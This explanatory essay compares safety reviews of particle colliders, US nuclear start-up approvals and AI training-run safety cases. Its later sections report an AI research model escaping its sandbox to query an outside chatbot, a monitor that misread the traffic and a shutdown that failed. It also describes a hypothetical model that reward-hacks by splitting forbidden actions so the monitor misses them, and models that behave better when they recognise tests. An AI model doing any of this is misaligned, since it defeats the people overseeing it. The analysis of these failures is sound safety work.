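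Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rújula and Ulrich Heinz based their bound on stars instead. Strangelets made in deep space would eventually be swept into new stars and make them explode. They used the number of exploding stars that astronomers see to derive an upper bound of 2 in 100 million on the chance of a disaster over RHIC's ten-year life. But this bound fails if strangelets last long enough to be dangerous on Earth but decay before a star can form. Jaffe and colleagues conceded that no "totally satisfactory, totally empirical limit" existed. They added that the odd assumptions needed to make the bounds fail would not make a disaster at RHIC any more likely.

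The management of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, commissioned two safety reviews of its Large Hadron Collider (LHC). *Study of potentially dangerous events during heavy-ion collisions at the LHC* (Blaizot, Iliopoulos and colleagues, 2003) had six authors, mostly from outside institutions. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) had five, four of whom worked at CERN. The second team calculated that cosmic-ray collisions on Earth had already produced the equivalent of about 100,000 complete LHC programs.

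Speed was again the difficulty, because a small black hole made by a cosmic ray might fly straight through the Earth, while one made at the LHC could stay. Physicists expected any such black hole to evaporate almost instantly through Hawking radiation, but no experiment had detected that process directly. Ellis and colleagues therefore asked what would happen if the theory was wrong. Electrically charged black holes made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth and Sun, yet both have survived. Neutral ones would have stopped inside white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are so dense that the black holes would have consumed them long ago, but astronomers can still see old stars of both kinds.

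The president of the CERN Council, the governing body of member states, asked for a further opinion. The CERN Scientific Policy Committee's *SPC Report on LSAG Documents*, written by a panel of five that included the Nobel laureate Gerard 't Hooft, fully endorsed the review. The panel noted that the white-dwarf argument would need more work before it could be applied to much more powerful colliders. The committee's 20 members, all external scientists, agreed unanimously, according to CERN (2008). This process was stronger than Brookhaven's because someone outside the laboratory's management asked for the second opinion. Still, almost everyone involved was a physicist, even though how much risk the public should bear is not a physics question.

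### Multiplying by the world's population

Kent's main objection concerns that last question. Take the bound of 2 in 100 million from the exploding stars. Most people would ignore a risk of that size to themselves. But this disaster would have killed everyone, and the world then had about 6 billion people:

0.00000002 × 6,000,000,000 = 120 expected deaths

Kent doubts that any government would have allowed RHIC to run if it were certain to kill 120 people. A 1 in 50 million chance of killing a world population of 6 billion has the same expected death toll, and it is at least as bad if people are averse to large losses. At the weakest of the Moon bounds, 1 in 100,000, the expected toll is 60,000 deaths.

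Kent is careful to treat these figures as upper bounds rather than estimates. The true risk could be zero, and he thinks it is if current theory is right. He objects to people calling the bounds sufficient on their own. He argues that if a bound is the only reassurance available, one should ask whether one would go ahead knowing that the risk was exactly that high. De Rújula told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. That seems a poor answer, since the multiplication is ordinary risk analysis. A better answer, which the Brookhaven panel eventually gave, is that the case for safety never depended on the bound alone.

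They had taken a different position in the first version of their paper, which described bounds as weak as 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent objected, they withdrew this and wrote that they were not trying to decide what risk was acceptable. Kent understood that the US government had authorized the experiments based partly on the first version. As far as he knew, Brookhaven never asked for approval again, and its website still linked to the old text in April 2003.

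Kent uses an existing safety rule to estimate what risk of killing everyone would be acceptable. For certain accidents at a nuclear waste site that might kill about five people, British radiation authorities required the yearly risk to be below one in a million. The world's population is roughly a billion times larger, so applying the rule consistently would mean a limit a billion times lower, or 10<sup>-15</sup> a year. If future generations count too, he gets 10<sup>-22</sup>.

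Several people suggested a more relaxed standard, which would accept an artificial risk if it is smaller than the natural risk of extinction by asteroid, about one in a billion a year. Kent replies that an unavoidable danger does not entitle anyone to impose an avoidable one. He concedes that the benefits of research might justify a looser limit than his, but the laboratory would then have to argue that the benefits are worth the risk, and no one could call the risk negligible.

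### When the safety argument may be wrong

Limits as low as Kent's create a new problem, because people make mistakes much more often than once in a million billion times. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote the 2008 CERN review, once spoke of a probability below 10<sup>-40</sup> for a black-hole disaster. The chance of an error in the reasoning behind such a number must be far larger than the number itself.

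Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned this into a formula. Let X be the catastrophe, and let A mean that the safety argument is sound. A risk report gives only P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound. The probability that matters is:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion, but its argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed the risk is one in a thousand. The case where the argument is sound contributes about one in a billion to the total risk. The case where it is flawed contributes a thousandth of a thousandth, or one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error.

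Retraction rates offer a rough check on the guess that the chance of a serious flaw is one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Physicists may be more careful, but they have also made dangerous mistakes. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had neglected the contribution of one form of lithium. The fallout fatally injured a Japanese fisherman.

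The collider arguments had flaws too. In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because nobody would be around to observe its destruction. They corrected for this and still found a risk below one in a trillion a year, so the conclusion held even though the original argument had been incomplete. According to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, advances in string theory also cast doubt on Wilczek's reasons for thinking that colliders could not make black holes.

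The weak point of the formula is P(X|not A), the probability of catastrophe if the safety argument is flawed. A flaw in a proof that something is safe doesn't make it dangerous. If the risk given a flawed argument were also one in a billion, the total would stay at one in a billion. Ord and colleagues admit that nobody has much idea what value to use for the LHC, so they show what a defender would have to believe. If society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths, and the argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the risk given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 percent. They thought it overly bold to assume this without further argument. Many physicists would readily assume it, since a disaster would require several well-supported ideas to fail together in a particular way. The formula can't settle this disagreement, which is about how much confidence to place in physics as a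 whole.

A second safety argument that would hold even if the first failed lowers the estimated chance of catastrophe, and Ord and colleagues praise the CERN work on black holes for this reason. They also recommend that one team assess the risk as objectively as it can while a second tries to demonstrate a danger. Kent had described a similar division in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, but his first team has to argue for safety.

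### What carries over to AI

The safety case for particle colliders rested mainly on settled physical theory and on billions of years of similar collisions in nature. AI developers have no settled theory that predicts what a large model will do after training, and no comparable natural record. Earlier models provide some experience, but it is a limited guide because developers train each new model to be different.

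Testing cannot show that a risk is low enough when the acceptable level is very small. If nothing goes wrong in n independent trials, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the chance of failure per trial is about 3/n. Showing that a risk is below one in a million would therefore take about 3 million trials without a failure, and Kent's 10<sup>-15</sup> would take 3 million billion. The trials would also have to resemble real use, which they may not if the model can detect that it is being tested.

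The formula for flawed arguments still applies here. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer puts the risk of a disastrous run at one in a million, but there is a 1 in 20 chance that its tests missed something important, in which case the risk is 1 in 100. The total risk is about 1 in 2,000, and the developer's own estimate hardly affects it. The developer would therefore do better to investigate whether the tests miss things, and to build containment that would work even if they did, than to refine the one-in-a-million estimate. Containment helps less if the same failure defeats both safeguards, as might happen with a model capable enough to hide its abilities from testers and escape its computing environment.

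Another useful practice from collider safety work is to make predictions that early results can disprove. Ellis and colleagues said that the first thousand heavy-ion collisions at the LHC would be enough for an initial test of the model behind their strangelet argument. LHC data later confirmed the model's key ingredients, according to CERN's *The safety of the LHC*. A developer could similarly write down what it expects a checkpoint to be able and unable to do, and stop the training run if the forecast is wrong.

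Some people doubt that probabilities for AI catastrophe mean anything without statistics behind them. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that the engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 had no large trials to draw on either. Rough expert judgment is often the only evidence available, and a decision has to be made whether or not it is used. A second objection, known as Pascal's mugging, is that if tiny probabilities of enormous disasters count, anyone can block anything by imagining a big enough disaster. The paper answers that the probabilities people claim for AI are "very far from tiny". This is right, but it changes the problem. When a stated risk is already several percent, the chance of a hidden flaw adds little to it, and the question is whether anybody may accept such a risk at all.

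Tegmark has urged AI companies to calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that they will lose control of a very powerful AI. Critics could at least challenge a published number. Kent advises agreeing on the acceptable limit well before the experiment, with input from experts who have no stake in it. Otherwise, people who want to proceed can adjust the limit or the estimate until the estimate falls within the limit. Compton's own figure was just below the limit he had set, and Kent could find no calculation that would have produced that figure.

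## How nuclear facilities earn permission to start

Nobody seems to have made Compton justify his figures in writing. In the 1940s the main safeguard was often the skill of whoever was doing the experiment. The US Department of Energy, which inherited the bomb laboratories, hires contractors to run most of its laboratories and weapons plants. Before a contractor may start hazardous nuclear work, it must now explain in writing why the work is safe, and the department must explain in writing why it agrees.

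### Two accidents with the same core

In August 1945 the Los Alamos laboratory had a plutonium sphere of about 6 kilograms, made for a third bomb. On its own, the sphere lost too many neutrons to reach criticality, the point at which a chain reaction sustains itself. Surrounding it with material that reflected neutrons back brought it closer. Physicists wanted to know how much of this material it took to reach criticality, so they added it by hand while watching a neutron counter.

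On the evening of August 21, five weeks after the Trinity test, Harry Daghlian was stacking tungsten carbide bricks around the core, alone except for a security guard. When the counter showed that one more brick would take the assembly past criticality, he pulled the brick away but dropped it onto the stack. He knocked it off and began taking the stack apart, but he had already received a fatal dose of radiation. He died 25 days later.

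The laboratory then required at least two people for such experiments, two neutron monitors with audible alarms, and a written plan that covered what might go wrong. It also began designing remotely operated equipment. Experiments by hand continued in the meantime, and on May 21, 1946, Louis Slotin used the same core to demonstrate one to colleagues. He lowered a beryllium shell over the core and held the shell open with a screwdriver blade instead of the usual spacers. The screwdriver slipped and the shell closed. Slotin threw it off almost at once, which probably saved the others, but he died nine days later.

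Seven other people were in the room, which easily met the two-person rule, but their presence made no difference because safety depended on one man's grip. Los Alamos then stopped doing critical experiments by hand and moved the operators to a control room about a quarter of a mile away.

Binding federal rules on written safety analysis came decades later. The Department of Energy issued them in stages between 1994 and 2001, after a 1988 law and criticism from outside assessors, according to its *Nuclear Safety Management* (2020). Under the current definitions, which FindLaw reproduces, even an assembly designed to stay below criticality is a reactor if it could reach criticality. An experiment like Slotin's would therefore count as running a reactor.

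### The written case and the written reply

The rule, Part 830 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 830), sorts nuclear facilities into hazard categories by how much radioactive material they hold and how much harm they could do. Category 1 is the most dangerous.

For any facility in the top three categories, the contractor writes a documented safety analysis, which describes the conditions in which the facility will operate, the boundaries within which it is safe, and the controls on each hazard. A new facility needs a preliminary version during design or construction.

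The department replies with a safety evaluation report, in which federal staff record whether the analysis is good enough, why they are approving it, and on what conditions. eCFR's *DOE approval of safety basis* bars a contractor from operating a new facility until the department has issued this report. The report records the reasons for approval, which a signature alone would not. If the facility later turns out to be unsafe, an investigator can check whether the contractor got something wrong or the department overlooked a problem.

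The approved package also sets limits, called technical safety requirements. They can include the highest temperature or pressure allowed, the equipment that must be working, and how often staff must test it. An appendix explains the basis for each limit. Contractors may generally write less about smaller hazards, but the department said in its 2001 notice on GovInfo that they may not use this flexibility to justify looser limits.

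### The readiness review and the signature

A readiness review checks the actual facility, which may differ from the one described in the approved analysis. The Department of Energy's order *Verification of Readiness to Startup or Restart Hazard Category 1 and 2* (August 5, 2026) sets out the current procedure. A federal review normally takes three weeks: one for reading documents, one for interviews and demonstrations on site, and one for writing up. Among other things, reviewers check that operators know their jobs, that drills work, and that staff are using the latest version of each procedure.

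The team must state whether, in its opinion, the facility will adequately protect workers, the public and the environment. It sorts the problems it finds into those that the contractor must fix before starting and those that can wait. Once the contractor has resolved the first group and has approved plans for the second, a designated official can authorize the start in a memorandum. For work on the department's own sites, the 2026 order assigns that authority as follows:

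| What is starting | Who authorizes it |
|---|---|
| A reactor, for the first time | The Secretary of Energy or a designee |
| A newly built facility that is not a reactor | The department official who approves safety analyses, or a designee |
| A facility that the department shut down for safety reasons | The same official or a designee |
| A facility that has been idle for more than 24 months, or has had a major modification | A senior official of the contractor |

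Until recently, there were usually two reviews. Under the Department of Energy's *Verification of Readiness to Startup or Restart Nuclear Facilities* (2024), which the 2026 order replaced, the contractor reviewed its own readiness and then a federal team reviewed it again, though the two could sometimes work in parallel. Urgent findings from both reviews had to be resolved. The department's Office of Nuclear Energy adopted a single review in August 2025, in its own *Verification of Readiness to Startup or Restart Hazard Category 1 and 2* (2025), and the 2026 order extended the single review to the whole department. The 2026 order also dropped the third hazard category from the review requirement.

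Either the contractor or the department now does the review, depending on who will authorize the start. In the case in the table's last row, the contractor reviews itself and one of its own officials authorizes the start. The department still has to approve the safety analysis for a major modification, so federal staff see the argument, but they no longer have to check for themselves that the facility matches it. The 2024 order barred every member of a federal team from reviewing a facility for which they had direct responsibility. The 2026 order keeps that bar for the team's leader but applies it to the other members only "to the maximum extent possible".

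### When a change needs fresh approval

Facilities change after they open, and asking the department to approve every new valve would be hopeless. The rule deals with this through the unreviewed safety question. When a contractor wants to change the facility or its procedures, or to run a test that the safety analysis does not describe, it must ask:

1. Could the change make an accident that the analysis considered more likely or more harmful? This includes malfunctions of important safety equipment.
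2. Could it create the possibility of a different type of accident or malfunction?
3. Might the analysis fail to cover the worst case, or be inadequate in some other way?

One yes is enough. The contractor must then get the department's approval before acting.

In an invented example, workers handle plutonium powder in sealed cabinets. The approved analysis of a fire in the room is based on the assumption that at most 2 kilograms of powder could burn. The calculated dose to a person at the site fence is 10 millisieverts, or a few years' worth of natural background radiation. A manager wants to replace the cleaning fluid with one that works faster but is flammable. This could make a fire more likely, so the answer to the first question is yes. Even if the manager believes that a better extinguisher would more than make up for the added risk, and could well be right, the department has to agree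 before anyone uses the new fluid.

Now suppose the new fluid does not burn but can react with residues and burst its container. If the analysis considered only fires, a burst container is a new type of accident, and the answer to the second question is yes.

The third question can arise when nobody has proposed a change. Say a stock check finds 3 kilograms of powder in the room. If the dose rises in proportion, the worst case is now 15 millisieverts, and the approved figure of 10 is too low. This part of the rule, reproduced in FindLaw's *Unreviewed safety question process*, requires the contractor to make the facility safe, notify the department, work through the test and promptly report the result. The contractor must also submit a safety evaluation before lifting any restrictions it imposed.

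The test is whether a change falls outside what the department has already reviewed. That question is easier to answer and harder to evade than whether the change is dangerous. This would make the test useful for AI training, where a run can acquire new tools or tasks halfway through. OpenAI's discovery in August that Astra might have reached the Critical level would have required a yes to the third question.

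The weak point is that contractors apply the test themselves, using a procedure the department has approved. They send the department a summary of their determinations once a year. If a contractor wrongly answers no, the change goes ahead, much as risky virus research could escape federal review when the funding agency did not refer it.

Small changes can also add up. In 2020, the department stopped requiring contractors to also ask whether a change would reduce a "margin of safety", and dropped the requirement that it approve an updated analysis every year. It argued that the margin question was vague and had never caught anything the other questions missed, and that approval should happen change by change, not in a yearly review of changes it had already approved. Commenters worried that nobody would notice the cumulative effect. Their worry seems fair, since the department promised only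 to consider more guidance on this.

### Sponsors and licensors

The department approves work that it also wants done. It owns the site, pays the contractor and answers to Congress for results. Its reviews still have value because its staff know the facilities well and would share the blame for an accident. But they may find it hard to delay a project their own leaders have promised.

With this conflict in mind, Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing in 1975. It builds no reactors and decides through a largely public process whether commercial reactors may run. The Department of Energy, created two years later, inherited the power to approve its own reactors. Orrick's *Proposed NRC Rule Leverages DOE and DOW Authorizations for More Efficient Licensing* (2026) explains that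 the department may authorize reactors built under contract with it and on its account, but not those that run commercially as part of an electric utility system.

The two agencies also differ in how freely they can change their rules. The department has to publish changes to federal regulations such as 10 CFR 830 and invite comments, but its orders, including the one on start-up, are internal directives that it can rewrite without consulting the public.

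An AI company that approves its own training run is even less independent than the department, which is a separate organization from the contractor and deals with it under a contract and a federal rule.

### Faster approvals since 2025

In May 2025, President Trump signed an executive order under which the Secretary of Energy "shall approve at least three reactors" in a new pilot program, with the goal of bringing each to criticality by July 4, 2026. The secretary therefore had instructions to approve reactors before anyone had reviewed a design. The Department of Energy selected 11 projects from 10 companies in August 2025. NPR (2025) reported that the NRC was only consulting on the program, and that the department's nuclear energy office had asked universities for volunteers to help speed up the safety reviews.

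Brumfiel (2026) revealed in *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules* that the department also rewrote its orders for these reactors and shared them with the companies but not with the public. The rewrite cut over 750 pages, about two-thirds of the total, from more than a dozen orders. The new versions dropped the principle that operators should keep radiation doses as far below the legal limit as is reasonably achievable. They also reduced record-keeping and no longer required an engineer to be responsible for understanding each critical safety system. Each company also got a "Concierge Team", whose members reported directly to the Secretary, to speed up its application.

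The department published the orders after NPR filed a records request, according to NPR's *Secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules are made public* (2026). The department described them as a modernization that maintained safety and security standards.

Four companies met the deadline: Antares Nuclear, Deployable Energy, Valar Atomics and Aalo Atomics (Washington Examiner, *Trump celebrates nuclear developers who hit ambitious July 4 deadline*, 2026). The department approved Valar's preliminary analysis in February and its documented safety analysis in late April, and the reactor went critical on June 18 (ExchangeMonitor, 2026).

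Supporters think the country is finally learning by building. "We haven't done anything this fast, basically ever," Nick Touran, an executive at a nuclear company outside the program, told Brumfiel for *Red, white and glowing blue* (2026). Kathryn Huff, who ran the department's nuclear energy office from 2022 to 2024, agreed that the principle on radiation doses was worth reconsidering because people had often applied it too strictly. But she objected to the secrecy and wanted the public to be able to discuss the looser environmental rules.

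Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, called the race "essentially an exercise in public relations" and thought the cuts discarded decades of safety lessons. He added that a working test reactor is very different from one that can produce electricity safely and steadily. Valar's reactor was producing tens of kilowatts of heat in June, while its planned commercial version would generate 5 megawatts of electricity.

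The start-ups show that the deadline was achievable, which several experts had doubted, but they provide very little evidence about safety. Even if half of all such start-ups ended in an accident, four in a row would still happen without one about one time in sixteen.

The department's approvals will also affect commercial licensing. On October 22, 2026, the NRC finalized a rule that lets commercial applicants use analyses and test data from reactors that the department or the military has authorized (Patel, 2026, *NRC Finalizes Rule Allowing Reactor Applicants to Use DOE, DOW Demonstration Data*). The NRC had earlier said it planned to "build on DOE's analysis for future licensing, not repeat it", according to TechSpot. Allison Macfarlane, a former NRC chair, replied that the commission could use the department's work as an input but had to do its own analysis. Her concern is justified,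 because if the second reviewer starts from the first one's conclusions, an error made under deadline pressure can pass through both reviews.

### Delay, paperwork and the value of a record

The main objections to the old system are that it takes too much time and money. Huff told Brumfiel that research reactors typically take at least two years to build once construction begins. The pilot companies moved much faster, but it is hard to know how much of the difference came from shorter rules, because they also had private money, small designs and the Secretary's attention. The final readiness review takes only about three weeks, so most of the delay must come from elsewhere, such as design, construction and the safety analysis.

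Shorter rules can even create work. Christopher Hanson, who chaired the NRC until Trump fired him in 2025, said detailed rules showed contractors how to comply, and that compliance is less clear without them. Tison Campbell, a former NRC lawyer, feared that companies following the looser orders could break other laws, such as the Clean Water Act, that the old orders had helped them avoid breaking.

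People usually defend the paperwork by saying that a later reader can find mistakes in it. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens at nuclear facilities, but it has happened with particle colliders, where Kent could challenge the Brookhaven panel's "comfortable margin of error" because the panel had published it. Reviewers could also compare the old and rewritten nuclear orders, because the old ones were public and NPR had obtained the new ones. They found that a ban on most radioactive discharges into public sewers had become advice that such discharges "should be avoided". Keeping fewer records saves money now but leaves later reviewers with less to check.

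## The written safety case for an AI training run

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI proposed a rule for AI much like the nuclear one, writing that "structured safety documentation should be required" before a developer continues any frontier RL run. The proposal came out around the same time as news that OpenAI had paused training its newest models.

OpenAI wrote that the documentation would ideally amount to a safety case, a structured written argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough in a stated setting. Engineers in other dangerous industries have long written such cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines them as defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Buhl and colleagues had already applied the idea to development, including training and fine-tuning. The stated setting is essential to the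 argument, so a case for training a model in a sealed computing environment doesn't cover the same model with an internet connection.

### OpenAI's procedure

卜 described the procedure in OpenAI's guidelines, which goes roughly as follows:

1. The developer prepares the case. It has to cover alignment training (how the developer avoids teaching the model bad behavior), containment (what keeps the model inside its computing environment) and monitoring (how staff would notice misbehavior).
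2. A different colleague writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the case and gives an independent estimate of the risk.
3. The training team replies to the dissent report.
4. Senior leaders review the case. They include the head of the research department or a vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.
5. If somebody later finds a problem that might invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, the company immediately starts its plan for suspending every run affected.

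For alignment training, the guidelines call for people and software to review the training data, and for AI agents to find and repair RL tasks on which a model could score well by cheating. Developers should also track whether the model recognizes when it is being tested and behaves differently. Containment requires several layers of protection, which the company's own testers keep trying to break, and tamper-proof records of what the model did. The monitoring should catch nearly all misbehavior of known kinds, which presumably means more false alarms. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time, the run should pause automatically.

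The dissent report is the most unusual step. Its author has to set out the case against the run and estimate the risk, whereas an ordinary reviewer can approve a document just by finding nothing wrong with it. The training team has to reply to the report. The report's value depends on who writes it, because a colleague who will soon need the training team's goodwill may go easy on them.

The senior leaders in charge of a run answer for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and their performance reviews take this into account. That gives them a reason to care about safety, but it could also give them a reason to play down small incidents. The tamper-proof records help prevent this, as does a requirement that auditors have enough access to check the case. Internal overseers, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, should be able to see the case too.

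A failed safety case can affect other runs, because the developer may have used a misaligned model to write training data or score another model's answers before anybody noticed the problem. ITHome, a Chinese technology news site, reported that OpenAI wants developers to be able to identify all such uses so they can undo the effects.

Under the US Department of Energy's procedure for nuclear facilities, federal staff must write down why they accept a contractor's analysis. 卜's account includes a dissent report and a reply, but seems to lack written reasons from the leaders who let the run proceed. A later investigator could see what the objector feared and how the team answered, but not why the leaders found the answer good enough.

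### How much of it was in force

OpenAI wrote the guidelines as recommendations. It called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that cases for AI could yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unplanned complexity. It was still working on a framework to codify the practices. According to 卜, OpenAI was already applying the recommendations internally and expected to keep revising them over the following weeks.

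OpenAI's formal framework, issued in May, mainly covered deployed models. So in late September the vetoes were a published intention that the company had begun to carry out, but not yet a rule that an outsider could accuse it of breaking.

OpenAI was already using safety cases and had one for a model that got out of its sandbox on September 20. The Jakarta Post reported that training had resumed by October 24. In November, OpenAI described its first assessments by outside organizations as "complementing our safety cases" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). The quoted passage links to the September guidelines, which suggests that they were still the main public account.

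OpenAI then proposed extending the idea to the whole industry. Under the plan, described in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), every developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before its models passed an agreed threshold of ability. The proposal left open where the first threshold should be and what a developer would have to show to pass it, so nobody can yet tell whether the plan would ever stop a run.

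### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case begins with a claim, such as "continuing this run for four weeks will not cause serious harm outside the company". The claim is too broad to test directly, so the writers break it into smaller ones. For each smaller claim, they give evidence, such as a test result or an inspection record, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. People often leave out the argument because it seems obvious. But "testers failed to break out of the sandbox" supports "the model cannot break out" only if the testers were at least as good at breaking out as the model.

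In one real example, Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deception, agreed to assess four claims at OpenAI about subversion, in which a model covertly works against its developers' intentions. As Mowshowitz quotes them, the claims are that training did not encourage subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. The claim about internal use depends heavily on the claim about detection, because a clean record would prove very little if staff could not detect subversion.

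Consider a hypothetical RL run in which a model practices writing and repairing software for four weeks. The developer's case might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Claim | Evidence | Argument | Chance that the claim is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training has not taught the model to get around restrictions | Staff read 2,000 of the training tasks and found none that rewarded it | The sample resembles the rest of the tasks | 1 in 10 |
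| A model that tried to get out would fail | Expert testers spent a month trying and failed | The testers are better at this than the model | 1 in 20 |
| If it did get out, staff would stop the run before serious harm occurred | In 294 of 300 drills, monitors raised the alarm and the run stopped in time | A real escape would look like a drill | 1 in 50 |

Serious harm requires all three claims to be false. If the failures are independent, the chance of that is 1/10 × 1/20 × 1/50, or 1 in 10,000. Suppose new drills show that staff would be too late 4 times in 100 instead of 2. The risk doubles to 1 in 5,000, and the leaders might still reasonably accept it.

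Suppose an engineer then finds a batch of tasks outside the sample in which the model earned full marks by getting around a restriction. In some of them, it split a forbidden action into harmless-looking steps, and the monitor missed it. The first claim is false. The second is much weaker, because the model has been practicing a skill that the developer assumed it lacked. The third is also much weaker, because the drills did not include actions split up in this way. If the leaders now put the chance of escape at 1 in 4 and the chance of a late response at 1 in 5, the risk is 1 in 20, which is 500 times the original figure.

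This finding defeats the safety case, so the developer would have to stop training, repair the tasks and probably go back to a checkpoint from before the model trained on them. The finding is damaging mainly because it undermines all three claims, and the multiplication was valid only if they were independent. Someone writing a dissent report should therefore look for a fault that several safeguards share.

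A finding can also invalidate a safety case without showing that anything is dangerous. If the 300 drills had used different monitoring settings from the real run, the monitoring might still be excellent, but nobody would have evidence of it. OpenAI's rule appears to cover this situation, because it applies to problems that *might* invalidate a case.

### The case that failed in September

On September 20, an OpenAI research model had to identify the author of a blog post from a set of clues. *What Would It Take to Restart?* (Zinner, 2026) gives OpenAI's summary of the two assumptions behind the safety case: the model had no way onto the live internet, and monitoring would catch any attempt that got through.

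The first assumption was wrong. When its search tool returned nothing useful, the model found a way to send questions to a public chatbot outside its sandbox. It sent 18 questions about the task or about how to reach more of the internet, and most of the replies that OpenAI quoted were unhelpful.

The second assumption was partly right. The monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and someone was investigating three minutes later. But OpenAI searched its logs and found other contacts with the internet that the monitor had rated as less serious than they were. When the model reached the internet but got no useful information, the monitor sometimes classified this as a failure to reach it. OpenAI also had a separate detector for that kind of traffic, but it was configured to skip the environment where the model was running.

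The most revealing failure concerned automatic shutdown, which OpenAI's summary does not mention. The run should have stopped automatically after the alert, but it didn't. Staff were confused about whether it should have stopped, and someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. The claim that an escape can be ended needs its own evidence, separate from the evidence that it can be detected, such as a drill in which the run actually shuts down. The full safety case may have covered this, but if it did, the evidence was not good enough.

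The incident also weakens the argument that correct scoring keeps training from producing a tendency to escape. According to OpenAI, the scoring system already penalized this behavior correctly, and the model did it anyway. A developer who claims that training has not produced such a tendency therefore has to show how the trained model behaves, not only that the scoring was correct. OpenAI decided to start a fresh run instead of continuing to train that model.

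OpenAI had written beforehand that its grounds for going ahead included the model having no access to the internet, and that was no longer true. The written case therefore makes it harder to argue convincingly that 18 questions to a chatbot, which led to no serious harm, are no reason to stop work worth a great deal of money.

### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic's closest equivalent to a safety case is the Risk Report, which it introduced when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2026. In a Risk Report, Anthropic describes what its models can do, how they might contribute to a catastrophe and what safeguards are in place. It then assesses the overall remaining risk and explains why it thinks the benefits of going ahead outweigh that risk.

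Weighing benefits against risks makes a Risk Report broader than a safety case, which is an argument that the risk is low enough. A company that weighs benefits can admit that a risk is uncomfortably high and still proceed because it expects its models to help with, for example, medicine or safety research. This is more candid than calling every accepted risk small. But benefits and risks are hard to compare on one scale, and the company making the comparison also earns money from the models.

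Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months on models it has deployed, so a training run does not have to wait for one. If reports came out in January and June, Anthropic could start a run in February, give the model new tools in March and finish in May, before the next report was due. Other parts of the company's policy might still lead somebody to review the run.

They do have two advantages over OpenAI's procedure. The public can read them, whereas OpenAI released only a summary of the assumptions in its September case. They also cover many models together. A company that approves runs one at a time can accept ten small risks without anybody adding them up, much as a nuclear contractor can make a series of small changes that each seem harmless. A developer could write a safety case for each run and also publish a regular report on the total risk.

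### The marginal-risk argument

Anthropic may also consider marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what other developers' models already impose. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of AI development, and the careful ones would lose their chance to do safety research on the most capable models.

The argument is strongest for misuse, because withholding a model may protect nobody if a criminal can already get the same help from a rival's. But the reasoning fails when every company uses it. Suppose five companies have equally capable models, any one of which would give attackers enough help to create a 2 percent chance of disaster. Each company can truthfully say that its own model adds no risk, because the other four would be enough. All five then go ahead without any of them counting the 2 percent as its own.

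The argument is much weaker for accidents during training. A model that breaks out of one company's sandbox does not replace an escape that would have happened at another. If each of the five companies runs an independent 1 percent chance of a disastrous escape, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99<sup>5</sup>, or about 4.9 percent, so each company adds nearly its full 1 percent to the total. A developer can still argue that its run is worth that risk because it will make the industry safer, but that claim about benefits needs its own evidence.

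The argument also ties a company's standard to its competitors' behavior. If a rival becomes more reckless, the baseline risk rises and the company can justify more risk than before, although the world has become more dangerous. A developer whose unreleased model is the most capable in the world has no equally capable model elsewhere to use as a baseline.

The worry about competition remains. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* recounts OpenAI's argument that a company that holds back alone can lose ground to its rivals. OpenAI proposed that all the companies apply the same rules, which fits the five-company example better because no company could remove the 2 percent without the others.

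### Tests that the model may recognize

Much of the evidence in an AI safety case comes from tests, and a model that recognizes a test may behave better in it than it would elsewhere. If a model misbehaves in none of 3,000 realistic tests, its developer can be 95 percent confident that the true rate of misbehavior is below about 1 in 1,000. But if the model recognized 90 percent of the tests and behaved well for that reason, only 300 were informative, and the upper limit rises to about 1 in 100. If it recognized all of them and behaved well for that reason, the results provide no upper limit on the rate.

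A developer can make tests more realistic by building them from real work. After its long-running model misbehaved in internal use, OpenAI recreated some of those situations and ran the model again with new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. Such a replay is better evidence than an invented exercise, but it covers only situations in which the model had already misbehaved. OpenAI also noted that a replay does not always take the same course as the original, and that test conditions "will never perfectly match" those of actual use.

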